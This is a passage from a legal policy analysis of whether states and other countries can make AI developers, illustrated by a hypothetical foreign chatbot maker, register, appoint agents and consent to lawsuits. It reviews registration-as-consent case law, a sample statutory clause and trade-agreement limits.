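The estate argued that Norfolk Southern had raised the Commerce Clause too late, and in January 2025 the trial judge held that the railroad had waived the argument by leaving it out of its first objections to the suit. The railroad replied that the estate had filed an amended complaint, which under Pennsylvania law replaced the old one and allowed new objections. The judge overruled those objections without explanation. The justices were interested enough to request a response from the estate after it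 had chosen not to file one, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's online docket, *Norfolk Southern Railway Company v. Robert Willmore Mallory* (2026). They could still have concluded that the dispute over waiver made the case a poor one for settling the Commerce Clause question.

Trial judges in Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Kansas can continue to treat registration as consent to general jurisdiction, at least until the Supreme Court takes a case that presents the issue more clearly.

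### Company L and two claimants

Suppose a state requires Company L to consent to being sued there on any claim, wherever it arose. The first suit comes from a resident whom the chatbot harmed in the state. The state has both of the interests that Alito accepted, because the harm happened there and the claimant lives there. Defending the suit costs Company L money, but any company that sells a product to the public expects to answer for it in the places where it is sold. The Commerce Clause should not prevent the court from hearing this claim.

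The second claimant lives in another state and was hurt there, but sues in this one because it does not cap damages. Against this claim, Company L can make almost the same argument as Alito. If one in 100,000 of its 10 million users worldwide sued each year, this state's courts would receive four claims from local users and up to 96 from outsiders.

Company L also has a stronger argument under *Davis* than BNSF because, like the railroad in *Davis*, it has no physical operations in the state. The state could answer that Company L does more than solicit business there, since it sells subscriptions to residents and delivers the service on their phones. Those activities help justify jurisdiction over disputes about residents' subscriptions, but it is hard to see how they justify jurisdiction over a dispute about a subscription held by someone in another state.

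A resident who was hurt while living elsewhere falls between these two. Alito's point about a convenient court favours the state, but the injured man in *Terte* had become a Missouri resident before he sued and still could not keep the Rio Grande in the case. A law that covers such residents is likely to be challenged.

### Whether a state can demand registration at all

Company L might instead argue that the state cannot make it register on any terms, because it sells only across borders. *Eli Lilly* gives this argument some support. Lilly had an office in Newark and staff who promoted its drugs to New Jersey doctors and pharmacists, and the Court upheld the registration duty because of that local activity. It added that New Jersey could not have required a certificate if Lilly had only sold from outside the state to New Jersey wholesalers.

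*Allenberg Cotton v. Pittman* (1974) applied that limit. Allenberg, a Tennessee cotton merchant, agreed through a local broker to buy a Mississippi farmer's crop. The farmer did not deliver, and Allenberg sued. Mississippi's highest court threw out the suit because Allenberg had not registered to do business in the state. The US Supreme Court reversed. Allenberg had no office or warehouse in Mississippi, and its cotton there was waiting to be sorted and shipped out of state. Its business lacked the "localization or intrastate character" that the Court required before a state could insist on registration.

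Company L looks more like Allenberg than Lilly. A state that simply extended its general company registration law to every online business, and closed its courts to those that did not comply, would risk a court applying *Allenberg*.

A registration condition for AI systems has a better chance because it regulates a product that residents use, rather than merely doing business. The Supreme Court also gives physical presence less weight than it once did. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), it allowed South Dakota to make online retailers with no local premises collect sales tax, reasoning that a company can have a substantial presence in a state through its website and its customers' devices. The law applied only to sellers that delivered more than $100,000 of goods or services into the state each year or made at least 200 separate sales there, limits the Court mentioned as a protection for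 small businesses.

*Wayfair* was a tax case and did not overrule *Allenberg*, so the question remains open. A drafter can make the condition more likely to survive by including a similar threshold. A threshold of $100,000 in revenue would exclude the student with the film-recommendation program, since it represents about 1,333 users at Company L's price of $75 a user. Enforcing the duty with a proportionate fine also helps, because barring an unregistered developer from suing on its contracts would repeat the sanction that failed in *Allenberg*.

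### Local companies and deposits

Naming an agent for service costs little, and developers based in the state can do it too, so that condition should pass the *Pike* test easily. Requiring a local company is much riskier. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down a New York rule that let out-of-state wineries ship wine to consumers only if they opened an office or similar premises in New York. The Court said it was suspicious of laws that make outsiders set up local operations in order to compete equally. A state that required Company L to form a subsidiary there would have to explain why an agent, a consent to suit and insurance would not protect residents equally well.

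A law that requires a deposit only from outside developers discriminates against them. The state could argue that local developers already have assets in the state to collect from, but some have very few. The state can achieve the same purpose without discriminating by requiring a deposit or insurance from every developer and excusing any, wherever based, that proves it can pay a large judgment.

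A deposit requirement also becomes more burdensome if other states copy it. A developer with 4,000 users in each of the fifty states, at $75 a user, earns $15 million a year. A single $12 million deposit would cost it $600,000 a year, or 4 percent of its revenue. If every state required the same deposit, the developer would pay $30 million a year, twice its revenue. A court weighing the burden might well consider this possibility. The legislature can reduce the burden by accepting an insurance policy that covers users in several states, as long as the policy pays claims by the state's own residents.

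### Extra limits for foreign commerce

Because Company L is based abroad, a state's condition also affects foreign trade, where courts apply stricter limits. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), California counties had taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers that passed through the state's ports, although Japan already taxed the containers on their full value. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because it resulted in double taxation and because it prevented the federal government from "speaking with one voice" on foreign trade.

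The Court has since applied the one-voice test cautiously. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), it upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies despite years of foreign protests. Congress had known about the method and had not prohibited it, and the Court did not treat objections from the executive branch as a substitute for a federal statute. A protest from Company L's government would therefore not by itself invalidate a state's registration condition.

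Consent to local claims should cause little friction with other countries, since most expect a company to answer where it sells its products. General jurisdiction is harder to defend on this ground. BNSF's petition cites two claims that New York courts heard because the companies had offices in New York. One was against a Finnish airline over a blast of air at a Paris airport, and the other was over a hotel guest's fall in a London bathtub. If Company L had to answer in a US state for an injury to a user in Paris, France might reasonably object that the dispute belonged in its own courts.

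A condition that applied to a chatbot company in Singapore but not to one in California could also violate the Commerce Clause. In *Kraft General Foods v. Iowa* (1992), Iowa had taxed dividends from foreign subsidiaries more heavily than dividends from American ones. The Court held that a state may not favor domestic trade over foreign trade, even when its own companies gain no particular advantage. The state could not easily justify the difference by pointing to delays in serving papers abroad, because it can require every developer to name an agent. The phrase "foreign corporation," which also includes companies from the other 49 states, is therefore safer in a state law than a definition limited to other countries. Covering developers based in the state as well is safer still and adds almost no burden for them.

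### How Congress could authorise state conditions

Alito saw an advantage in basing the limit on the Commerce Clause, since Congress can change it. If Congress lets states impose a burden on interstate commerce, courts will not strike down a state law for imposing it. Congress did this for insurance in 1945 by leaving its regulation largely to the states, and the next year the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that fell only on out-of-state insurers. Congress cannot waive the Fourteenth Amendment, so a state would still have to satisfy due process.

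The authorisation has to be unmistakably clear. The AI LEAD Act's sentence letting states adopt stronger protections would probably not be enough. That sentence mainly keeps the act from overriding state law, and in *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982) the Court refused to treat a clause that merely preserved state authority as permission to burden interstate commerce. Unclear wording can also cause a lot of litigation, as it did with the railroad statute in Lynn's case.

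Congress could add a sentence such as: "A State may require a developer, as a condition of offering an artificial intelligence system to persons in that State, to register, designate an agent for service of process, and consent to suit there for injuries occurring in that State." That would remove most of the doubt that *Allenberg* creates. Congress could also permit general jurisdiction over nonresidents' claims, but claimants across the country could then sue in whichever of the consenting states they preferred.

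### Federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress can also do the opposite and override (preempt) state AI laws. As of early December 2026, it has not passed a general law doing so. In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from the bill.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The federal government, as well as developers, could therefore raise the arguments in *Mallory*. The order also asked for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, except those protecting children. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so Company L could not cite it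 as a reason not to register.

If Congress enacted Title IV of the AI LEAD Act, a developer could name a federal agent and also sign a state's consent to suit, so the two duties would not directly conflict. A broad federal ban on state laws regulating AI would be a much greater threat to a registration condition. A state can prepare for such a ban by putting the consent to local claims in its general rules on court jurisdiction and applying it to all sizeable online sellers, not just AI developers. Congress would then be less likely to preempt the consent requirement by accident, but a duty that broad would be more vulnerable under *Allenberg*. The state could also keep the narrower AI condition in a separate statute and let claimants rely on whichever survives.

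## Wording the consent: lessons from corporate registration laws

American states have required outside companies to register for well over a century, but few of their laws specify what a company agrees to by registering. Pennsylvania's does, which is a large part of why it survived in *Mallory*. Claimants have since asked courts in other states to find the same agreement in laws that do not mention it. Between December 2025 and July 2026, an appeals court in North Carolina accepted that argument and the supreme courts of Iowa and North Dakota rejected it. The decisions give a drafter a good idea of which wording courts will enforce.

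### Consent that courts inferred

Under section 303.06, a company that wants to do business in Minnesota must agree to accept court papers through a local agent or a state official. The section, which appears in the opinion BNSF (2026) reprinted, covers how papers reach the company and does not list the claims a court may hear. The Minnesota Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Rykoff-Sexton v. American Appraisal Associates* (1991) that a company consents to jurisdiction by appointing the agent. Tanner Lynn relied on that reading to sue BNSF in Minnesota over a derailment in South Dakota.

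Inferring consent to jurisdiction from an agreement to accept service made more sense when courts first did it. Before *International Shoe*, a court's power over a defendant depended largely on serving papers within the state, so agreeing to accept service there was close to agreeing to be sued there. Courts now treat service and jurisdiction as separate questions. A lawyer reading Minnesota's application form today would not learn that the company was accepting lawsuits over accidents in other states.

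The Kansas form goes a little further. The company agrees that "actions may be commenced against it" in Kansas courts, which mentions lawsuits but doesn't specify what they may be about. In 2006, the Kansas Supreme Court read the phrase as covering any claim.

North Carolina's form does not mention lawsuits. In February 2024 a jet belonging to PDII, a North Carolina company, was wrecked in Arkansas when cables in its tail snapped during takeoff. PDII sued several companies in its home state, including Textron, a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in Rhode Island. Textron had registered to do business in North Carolina, but it swore that it had no office, employees or bank account there and had not made or sold the aircraft.

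In *PDII, LLC v. Sky Aircraft Maint., LLC* (2025), the North Carolina Court of Appeals conceded that state law "does not explicitly state" that registering companies consent to jurisdiction. It inferred consent from two provisions. One gives a registered outside company the same duties and liabilities as a domestic one. The other lets North Carolina courts hear any claim against a domestic company, wherever the claim arose. The court concluded that a registered outside company can also be sued there on any claim.

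That reads a lot into a sentence about duties and liabilities. A company is open to suit on any claim where it is at home, and the jurisdiction provision lists domestic companies separately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of Amici Curiae*, which urged the state's Supreme Court to reverse, objected that the judges had cited five statutes without finding one like Pennsylvania's. The Chamber is a business lobby, but its criticism of the reading is fair. The equal-duties sentence comes from a model company law that many states have copied, so the same reasoning could open courts well beyond North Carolina to such suits.

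The state's Supreme Court put the ruling on hold in January 2026, two days after Textron asked it to, according to Carolina Journal's *Top court stays ruling that could ‘fundamentally transform’ NC suits*. *Civil Procedure Case Update* (Wise and Laizure, 2026) covers the state's appellate opinions up to June 1, 2026, and lists only the appeals court's decision in the case. A claimant who wants to rely on PDII should check the Supreme Court's docket first.

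Georgia reaches the same result through a definition. Its law on suing nonresidents defines "nonresident" to exclude any company "authorized to do or transact business in this state." In *Allstate v. Klein* (1992), the Georgia Supreme Court reasoned that a registered company must therefore be a resident, which anyone can sue there on any claim. The court kept that rule in *Cooper Tire v. McCall* (2021), a Florida man's suit over a tire failure in Florida, although it recognized the tension with recent US Supreme Court decisions. Bexis, who writes for the defence side, attributes the rule to a definitional error.

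None of these legislatures had expressly required companies to accept local courts' jurisdiction over every claim. A drafter could accidentally give an AI law that effect by copying a phrase such as "the same duties as a domestic company" from the general company law.

### Courts that refused

The Iowa Supreme Court took the opposite view sixteen days after PDII. *Kelchner v. CRST Expedited* concerned a trucking company registered in Iowa but headquartered in Indiana. Whitfield & Eddy's *Transportation Executive Summary* (2026) explains that the court held that a company does not consent to jurisdiction by registering and naming an agent. Iowa requires the agent "for service of process, notice, or demand," and the justices declined to read those words as covering jurisdiction. As Iowa Appeals notes, nobody had asked them whether Iowa could constitutionally require consent, so its legislature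 may still try to require it.

In a 2017 case against Walmart, Arizona's appeals court refused to find consent where the "statutes give no notice that such a waiver is the price of registration" (quoted by Bexis). It also saw little need to infer consent, because specific jurisdiction already lets a state hear claims about harm a company causes there. The Montana Supreme Court likewise refused to hear claims by BNSF workers injured in other states, although the railroad had registered in Montana and did business there. Mississippi's Supreme Court also declined to infer consent in *K&C Logistics v. Old Dominion Freight Line* (2023).

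From 1988, Delaware courts treated registration as consent to any claim. The Delaware Supreme Court abandoned that reading in *Genuine Parts v. Cepec* (2016), where a Georgia couple had sued a Georgia company in Delaware over asbestos exposure in Florida. It held that the registration statute dealt only with how to serve papers. Delaware had its own reason for caution, because many American companies incorporate there and would suffer if every other state adopted the earlier rule.

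In July 2026, North Dakota's highest court affirmed the dismissal of an asbestos suit against Union Carbide in *Egan v. Metropolitan Life*, according to Mealey's *Business Registration Doesn't Create Jurisdiction, North Dakota High Court Says* (2026). The court's summary in its *New opinions* (2026) says that registering "by itself, is not sufficient contact" for jurisdiction. That wording treats registration as one link between the company and the state, rather than as an agreement to jurisdiction.

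By Bexis's count, 42 states had precedent against general jurisdiction by registration, and only Pennsylvania, Georgia, Iowa, Kansas and Minnesota accepted it. Iowa has since rejected it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns against suits based on such jurisdiction, reports that state and federal courts in Connecticut disagree about what the state's registration law means.

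### Illinois's toxic-exposure law

Illinois shows that a legislature can make registration count as consent even after a court has held that it doesn't. In *Aspen American Insurance v. Interstate Warehousing* (2017), a dispute over a warehouse roof collapse in Michigan, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company did not consent to general jurisdiction by registering in the state. The legislature then passed a bill that treats registration as consent for some claims, and Governor Pritzker signed it on August 15, 2025.

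Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0352*, a company that registers in Illinois consents to general jurisdiction, but only for a lawsuit that "alleges injury or illness resulting from exposure" to a toxic substance, wherever the exposure occurred. Jones Day's *I Consent* (2025) adds that the court must have specific jurisdiction over at least one co-defendant. Suppose a worker breathed a solvent at an Indiana factory and later used the same solvent in Illinois, where a distributor had sold it. If the worker could sue the distributor in Illinois, the worker could also sue the solvent's registered manufacturer there, even for the exposure in Indiana.

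Several features are worth copying in an AI law. The legislature changed the company law and the jurisdiction statute together and cross-referenced them, so a court does not have to piece the consent together as the North Carolina judges did. Under the company law, as quoted in JD Supra's *Register to Do Business, Register to Be Sued?*, a company consents "to the exercise of general jurisdiction," which leaves little to interpret. The consent starts when a company registers or, if it is already registered, when its next annual report is due, according to Litchfield Cavo (2025). It ends only when the company formally withdraws, according to Alston & Bird (2025). A company already on the register therefore has a date by which to decide whether to stay, which answers Samsung's complaint about learning the consequences after registering.

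Limiting consent to claims about one type of product would protect AI developers much less than it protects chemical makers. A conglomerate that makes solvents, elevators and office chairs gains real protection from a consent that covers only solvents. But Company L makes only a chatbot, so "claims about AI systems" would cover nearly every injury claim anyone could bring against it, including claims by its 9.6 million users elsewhere. An AI law that copied the Illinois formula would come close to creating general jurisdiction over such a company, and would invite Alito's objection to suits with no local interest. The consent in an AI law therefore needs to be limited by where the harm happened.

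The co-defendant requirement is a poor substitute for that local link. If an AI law copied it, some outsiders could sue by finding a distributor to name as well. The resident hurt by Company L's chatbot, whom the law was meant to help, might have no one else to name and so be unable to sue.

The scope of the consent also depends heavily on one borrowed definition. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Senate Bill 328 May Impact Foreign Corporations in Toxic Tort Cases* quotes the definition of a toxic substance, which covers anything non-radioactive that can cause bodily injury or illness if a person swallows, breathes or absorbs it. That would include household bleach. The AI LEAD Act's definition of an AI system is similarly broad and covers a film-recommendation program.

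According to BillTrack50, Illinois also treats a company that does business without registering as having consented for 180 days after each unauthorized act of business. That removes one reason not to register, but it doesn't help anyone find the company.

### British Columbia's ordinary-residence rule

British Columbia gets wide jurisdiction from registration without using the word consent. Under its Court Jurisdiction and Proceedings Transfer Act, the province's courts can hear any claim against a person who is "ordinarily resident" there when the lawsuit begins. A company counts as ordinarily resident if it has a place of business in the province or if, as the law requires, it has named an agent there to receive court papers "generally." Companies from elsewhere must name such an agent when they register to carry on business. Registration leads to jurisdiction in much the same way in Georgia,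 except that British Columbia's legislature created the link deliberately.

The act also lets a judge decline a case if a court elsewhere is more appropriate, after considering convenience, which law applies and the risk of conflicting decisions. If a user in Paris sued Company L in Vancouver over an injury in France, the court would have power over the company because it is registered, but would probably leave the dispute to the French courts. This discretion makes a broad rule tolerable, though the parties would have to argue about the appropriate court in each doubtful case. A narrower consent would exclude the Paris claim from the start.

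A developer whose agent may accept only AI claims has arguably not named an agent for service "generally," so complying with an AI law would not make it a resident. A legislature with a similar statute should decide whether it wants registration to make developers residents and define the agent's authority accordingly.

### Japan's registration drive

Japan has tested whether foreign technology companies will register when a government presses them. Its Companies Act requires a foreign company that does continuing business in the country to register and name one or more representatives, at least one of whom must live in Japan. A representative can act for the company in lawsuits about its Japanese business. Large internet companies had largely ignored this long-standing duty, and people who wanted a platform to identify whoever had defamed them often had to serve papers in California or Ireland.

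In the spring of 2022 the Ministry of Justice and the communications ministry asked 48 foreign companies to register, according to press reports. The companies had already notified the government that they were providing telecommunications services in Japan, so officials had a list to work from. Google, Meta and Twitter were among those that registered. That summer the Ministry of Justice referred seven companies that had not registered to the Tokyo District Court for fines. The other 41 may not all have registered, because a company without continuing business in Japan had no duty to.

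The maximum fine was 1 million yen, about $7,400 at the exchange rate then. For Company L, that would be 0.025 percent of its local revenue. A fine that small probably had little to do with the results. Most of the well-known companies had Japanese subsidiaries, advertisers and dealings with regulators, and had reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Company L has none of these, so it could more easily ignore an official letter.

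Japan's Code of Civil Procedure lets its courts hear claims about a foreign company's business in the country, whether or not the company has registered. Registration does not amount to consent to every claim, but it gives claimants a local person to serve and a public record of who that person is. The companies therefore gave up little by registering, which may be one reason so many did. They might have resisted more if registering had exposed them to lawsuits from around the world.

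"Continuing business" is a vague trigger for registration. A company can argue that it does not apply, and an official has to answer each company's argument separately. Both can check a threshold based on the number of local users or the amount of local revenue.

### Whether consent to suit drives companies away

Opponents of consent by registration predict that companies will leave. The Chamber warned North Carolina's Supreme Court that some businesses would withdraw their registrations, others would pass the cost of litigation on to customers, and the courts would fill with disputes from elsewhere. Textron made the same prediction. Law360's *BNSF Railway Company, Petitioner v. Tanner Lynn* (2026) records that railroads and legal groups told the US Supreme Court that *Mallory* had already led to a wave of forum-shopping.

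The claim that companies will leave rests on argument alone. The Chamber gives no count of companies that have withdrawn from Pennsylvania since June 2023, or from Georgia in the three decades since *Klein*, and no before-and-after count of lawsuits in either state. It reports that registrations by outside companies in North Carolina stood at an all-time high in January 2026, but that was only a month after PDII, too soon to show any effect. Kokai, who works for the John Locke Foundation and wanted the court to take the case, wrote in *NC enjoys status as destination state but not for business lawsuits* that it was not clear the ruling would make the state a magnet for such suits.

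The Chamber's best figure concerns forum-shopping, not withdrawal. Out-of-state claimants brought 81 percent of the new pharmaceutical cases in Philadelphia in 2015, which suggests that claimants' lawyers will travel for a court they like. But that was eight years before *Mallory*, under a statute that had been in force since the 1970s. The Chamber attributes the figure to Philadelphia's efforts to attract mass injury claims, which were separate from the statute. The July 2016 article it cites is headlined "Out-of-State Pharma Filings Dip," so these filings fell while the statute stayed the same.

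A researcher could measure the effect fairly easily by comparing the withdrawals recorded in Pennsylvania's registry before and after June 2023 with those in Ohio's and New Jersey's over the same months. Even a jump in Pennsylvania's withdrawals would need careful interpretation. The Chamber explains that many companies register as a precaution, because North Carolina law does not define "transact business," and that some routinely register in all fifty states. A company like Textron, with no operations in North Carolina, could drop its registration there without its customers noticing.

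Such a study's findings about general jurisdiction would have little bearing on a narrow consent, under which a company like Company L loses little more than the chance to delay a case.

### A sample clause

The following wording is for a US state. It assumes that another section defines the AI systems and developers the law covers, with a minimum number of users or amount of revenue.

> (a) A developer that registers under this Act consents to personal jurisdiction in the state and federal courts located in this State over any civil claim alleging that an artificial intelligence system caused injury in this State, if the developer offered that system to persons in this State.
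>
> (b) "Injury" includes mental, reputational and financial harm.
>
> (c) The consent covers any injury from use of the system while the developer was registered, even if the developer has since withdrawn its registration.
>
> (d) The developer may not ask the court to dismiss or suspend such a claim because a court elsewhere would be more convenient.
>
> (e) An officer of the developer, and of each affiliated company that contracts with the system's users in this State, must sign this consent on the registration form, which must reproduce this section in full.
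>
> (f) Neither registration nor the appointment of an agent for service of process is consent to jurisdiction over any other claim.

Paragraph (a) uses the words "consents to personal jurisdiction" because *Kelchner* shows what can happen when a statute mentions only service. The paragraph names both sets of courts because of the disagreement in Connecticut.

The word "alleging" comes from the Illinois act. Without it, Company L could argue that the court had no power until the resident proved that the chatbot caused the injury, which would require a trial just to settle a preliminary objection.

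The words "in this State" after "injury" would have kept the Cepecs' claim out of Delaware and PDII's claim over the Arkansas accident out of North Carolina. They also give the clause the local interest that Barrett and Alito each found missing in *Mallory*. Any coverage for residents who were injured while living elsewhere should go in a separate paragraph.

The condition about offering "that system" follows *Ford*, so a resident who opened an account in another state does not have to show that Company L sold this subscription locally.

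Illinois's toxic-exposure law covers injury and illness, which would be too narrow for paragraph (b). If paragraph (b) left the definition of "injury" to the courts, a defendant could dispute whether the harm alleged in the PolyBuzz suit qualifies. Paragraph (b) determines only which court may hear the claim, and other law still decides whether the claimant can recover.

Paragraph (c) addresses a problem in some older laws, which let a company escape the consent it gave by registering if it withdraws before it is sued. Suppose Company L registers in March, harms a resident in June, withdraws in September and faces a lawsuit in December. Georgia's definition, which the PDII opinion quotes, depends on whether the company had authority to do business when the claim arose, so the resident could still sue. North Carolina's provision depends on the date of service and British Columbia's on the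 date the lawsuit begins, and under either the resident would be too late to rely on the registration. Pennsylvania avoids the problem by preserving jurisdiction over what happened while the company was registered.

Paragraph (d) rules out the argument OpenAI made in Ontario that there was a better place to sue. It may not bind a federal judge, who applies federal rules on that question. It also would not defeat a clause in Company L's terms of service sending disputes to private arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out such clauses, and only Congress can change that.

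Paragraph (e) answers the *Mallory* dissenters' objection to the railroad's forms. Affiliates must also sign because corporate groups divide their work. In PDII, Textron had registered in North Carolina but swore that it did not make aircraft, while its affiliate Textron Aviation did.

Paragraph (f) prevents a court from doing what Minnesota's did in *Rykoff-Sexton*. Its wording has precedents. Arkansas law provides that appointing an agent "does not by itself create the basis for personal jurisdiction," and *N.D. Cent. Code § 10-01.1-12* has a similar rule for unregistered companies that appoint one. Those laws only disclaim jurisdiction, whereas paragraph (f) also preserves the consent in paragraph (a). A registered developer can still contest jurisdiction over a claim from a user in Paris, and a resident can still sue at home.

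## Checking trade agreements and relations with other countries

A foreign developer's government can object to a registration condition even if the developer is willing to register. It may argue that the condition breaks a trade agreement, or that local courts are taking over disputes that belong elsewhere. If a US state ignores these objections, a court could strike down its law, and any country that ignores them could face tariffs on exports unrelated to AI.

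### Bans on requiring a local presence

Trade agreements often let companies sell services in another country without setting up a business there. Under article 15.6 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a member may not make another member's service supplier keep a representative office, set up a company or live in the country before selling to local customers (International Trade Administration, *Cross-Border Trade in Services*, 2023). Article 12.5 of the Korea–US agreement and article 10.6 of the CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada and Australia, have almost the same wording.

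These bans protect only suppliers from member countries. The United States is not in the CPTPP and has no similar agreement with China. A US state could therefore require Company L to open an office without breaching any of the three agreements if the company were based in Shanghai, but not if it were based in Toronto. A Chinese owner could not easily avoid this requirement by setting up a shell company in Toronto, because the USMCA lets a member deny the services chapter's protection to a company that is owned by outsiders and does no substantial business in another member country.

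A drafter should also check that the USMCA text is current, because the Trump administration made a review of the agreement one of its trade priorities for 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily.

### Whether naming an agent counts as a local presence

No leading trade ruling decides whether requiring a local agent for court papers breaches these bans, but the better answer is that it does not. The bans stop a country from requiring the supplier itself to set up an office or company or to live there. If Company L pays a local law firm to receive court papers, it still has no office in the country. RCEP, another Asia-Pacific trade agreement, supports this reading. The text in Thu Vien Phap Luat's *RCEP* (2020) treats a representative office as a business establishment for supplying a service, and a law firm that receives court papers does not supply a chatbot.

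Governments seem to read the bans in the same way. The EU-UK trade agreement also prohibits local-presence requirements for cross-border services, yet each side's privacy law requires many companies on the other side to name a local representative.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group for technology companies, criticized a plan to make foreign online retailers name agents in Korea. But in its *Comments on Korea's Proposed Amendments to the Electronic Commerce Act* (2024), CCIA conceded that requiring an agent was "not per se problematic" if companies could comply flexibly, for example by using a law firm. It objected to two further demands. A foreign company with a Korean subsidiary would have had to use that subsidiary as its agent, and the agent would have had to resolve customers' disputes itself. Under earlier Korean laws on privacy and telecommunications,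 agents only passed messages along.

Korea's AI law requires some foreign companies to name an agent. CCIA (2025) complained about this to the US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that negotiates American trade agreements. CCIA understood the law to make the agent liable for violations, and argued that this could work as a "disguised local presence mandate." The argument is a stretch, because making the agent liable does not give the company that hired it an office in Korea. But few law firms would accept unlimited liability for a client's chatbot. If nobody independent will take the job, the developer has to set up its own company to do it, so the rule requires a local presence in practice.

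CCIA represents companies that would have to comply, so its concession deserves more weight than its complaints. A legislature can stay within that concession by letting the developer appoint anyone with a local address, limiting the agent to receiving and forwarding legal papers, and stating that the agent is not liable for the developer's conduct. Title IV of the AI LEAD Act comes close, since its residence rule applies only to the agent and it imposes no liability on the agent.

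### Consent to suit and equal treatment

The bans on local-presence requirements do not prevent a legislature from requiring foreign developers to consent to suit, because a developer can sign the consent from abroad. But the agreements also require equal treatment. Article 15.3 of the USMCA requires each member to treat another member's service suppliers no less favorably than its own "in like circumstances." A U.S. state must treat them at least as well as it treats any American supplier in those circumstances.

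Consent to local claims should meet this standard because local developers already have to answer such claims. The duty to name an agent should meet it too, even in a law like Title IV that covers only foreign developers, because state company law already requires American companies to have agents. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a report from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, criticizes the duty to appoint a local representative in Korea's AI law for "singling out foreign firms." That criticism is weak when applied to receiving legal papers, because anyone can already deliver papers to a company with an office in Seoul. It would be stronger if the law imposed extra safety duties on foreign companies alone.

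Consent to general jurisdiction is harder to defend as equal treatment. A Toronto developer could be sued on any claim in both Ontario and the state, while a developer based in the state could normally be sued on any claim only in that state. Canada could make much the same comparison that Justice Alito made under the Commerce Clause.

### Deposits, insurance and local companies

The USMCA's services chapter expressly covers, but does not ban, rules that require "a bond or other form of financial security," so a deposit or insurance requirement is lawful if it treats foreign developers equally. A state that demanded a deposit only from foreign developers could argue that they are not in like circumstances with domestic ones, because they have no local property for a claimant to collect from. The agreement leaves some room for that argument because legitimate public welfare objectives count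 in the comparison. But an even-handed deposit rule, which also suits the Commerce Clause, is safer, provided it accepts a Canadian bank's guarantee as proof that a developer can pay.

Requiring a local company plainly breaches article 15.6, and article 15.5 separately bans rules that require "a specific type of legal entity." A legislature could instead let Company L choose between forming a local company and buying insurance. As long as an insurer will sell the cover at a reasonable price, the law doesn't require a local presence.

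### Exceptions that could save a stricter rule

Each agreement has annexes in which members listed rules they wanted to keep despite the bans. The United States listed its rule that a company must be formed under a US state's law to get a customs broker's licence, according to Law Insider's *Customs Brokers*. World Trade Institute's *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016), the text of the pact that became the CPTPP, includes a Brunei rule that requires certain companies to keep an office in the country or be resident there. Governments evidently thought rules like these would otherwise breach the agreements.

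A listed exception would protect a new AI law only if the country had reserved the power to adopt new restrictions in that sector. The exceptions for existing rules cover only those rules, their renewal, and amendments that do not make them more restrictive.

All three agreements also borrow general exceptions from the WTO's services agreement. These allow an otherwise prohibited measure if it is necessary to protect people's health, for example, or to enforce otherwise lawful rules on fraud, privacy or safety. The measure must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries or be a disguised restriction on trade. A local-company requirement would be hard to justify as necessary, as it would be under *Granholm*, because lighter conditions could probably protect the resident equally well.

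### The WTO services agreement

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers far more countries, including China and the EU's members, but contains no general ban on requiring a local presence. Each member lists the sectors it opens to foreign suppliers and any limits it keeps, separately for each way of supplying a service, such as selling from abroad or opening a local business. In its material on the agreement, the WTO also stresses that governments keep their right to regulate.

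A country that objects to a registration condition must first show that the country imposing it opened the relevant sector. The United States and the EU both opened computer services in the 1990s. Governments could argue at length over whether a companion chatbot is a computer service or a form of entertainment.

If the sector is open, the WTO's *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments* (2001) give a good idea of how each condition would be treated under WTO rules. Members adopted them to help draft lists of commitments, not as a legal interpretation.

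- **Registration:** A licensing requirement that applies equally to everyone is not a limit that members must list, unless it also contains a quota or a similar restriction.
- **Agent:** Whether a residency rule discriminates depends on the case. The guidelines contrast having to live in the country with having a mailing address there, and naming an agent is much closer to the mailing address.
- **Deposit:** Minimum capital requirements do not count as limits on market access, but a member must list them if they discriminate. A deposit would probably be treated in the same way.
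- **Local company:** A rule that foreign companies must establish subsidiaries is one of the guidelines' own examples of a limit on market access.

The guidelines do not deal with consent to suit. The equal-treatment rule would apply to it, as it does under the USMCA.

The best-known WTO case about selling online services from abroad shows how a government can lose the protection of the exceptions. Antigua, home to many online casinos, challenged American laws against internet gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the United States had, perhaps unintentionally, committed to opening its gambling market to foreign suppliers, and that its bans broke that commitment. It accepted that the bans were necessary to protect public morals, but the defense failed because the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.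 An AI law that exempted local developers from its main duties could fail for the same reason, even if its purpose were legitimate.

### Who can enforce the agreements

Company L could not raise any of this in an American court, because under the acts of Congress that put the USMCA and the WTO agreements into effect, only the federal government can ask a court to invalidate a state law for breaching them. A Toronto developer would have to persuade Canada to bring a complaint against the United States. If Canada won and the state law remained, Canada could withdraw trade benefits of equivalent value, perhaps by imposing tariffs on American farm products.

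A country that loses a WTO complaint can currently block the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. That makes a government more likely to skip the complaint and use tariffs or negotiation instead.

### Comity and the choice of law

Comity is the respect that one country's courts and lawmakers give to the laws and interests of another. It affects which country's law governs a dispute and which country's courts decide it. A registration condition can settle which courts decide a dispute without settling which law governs it.

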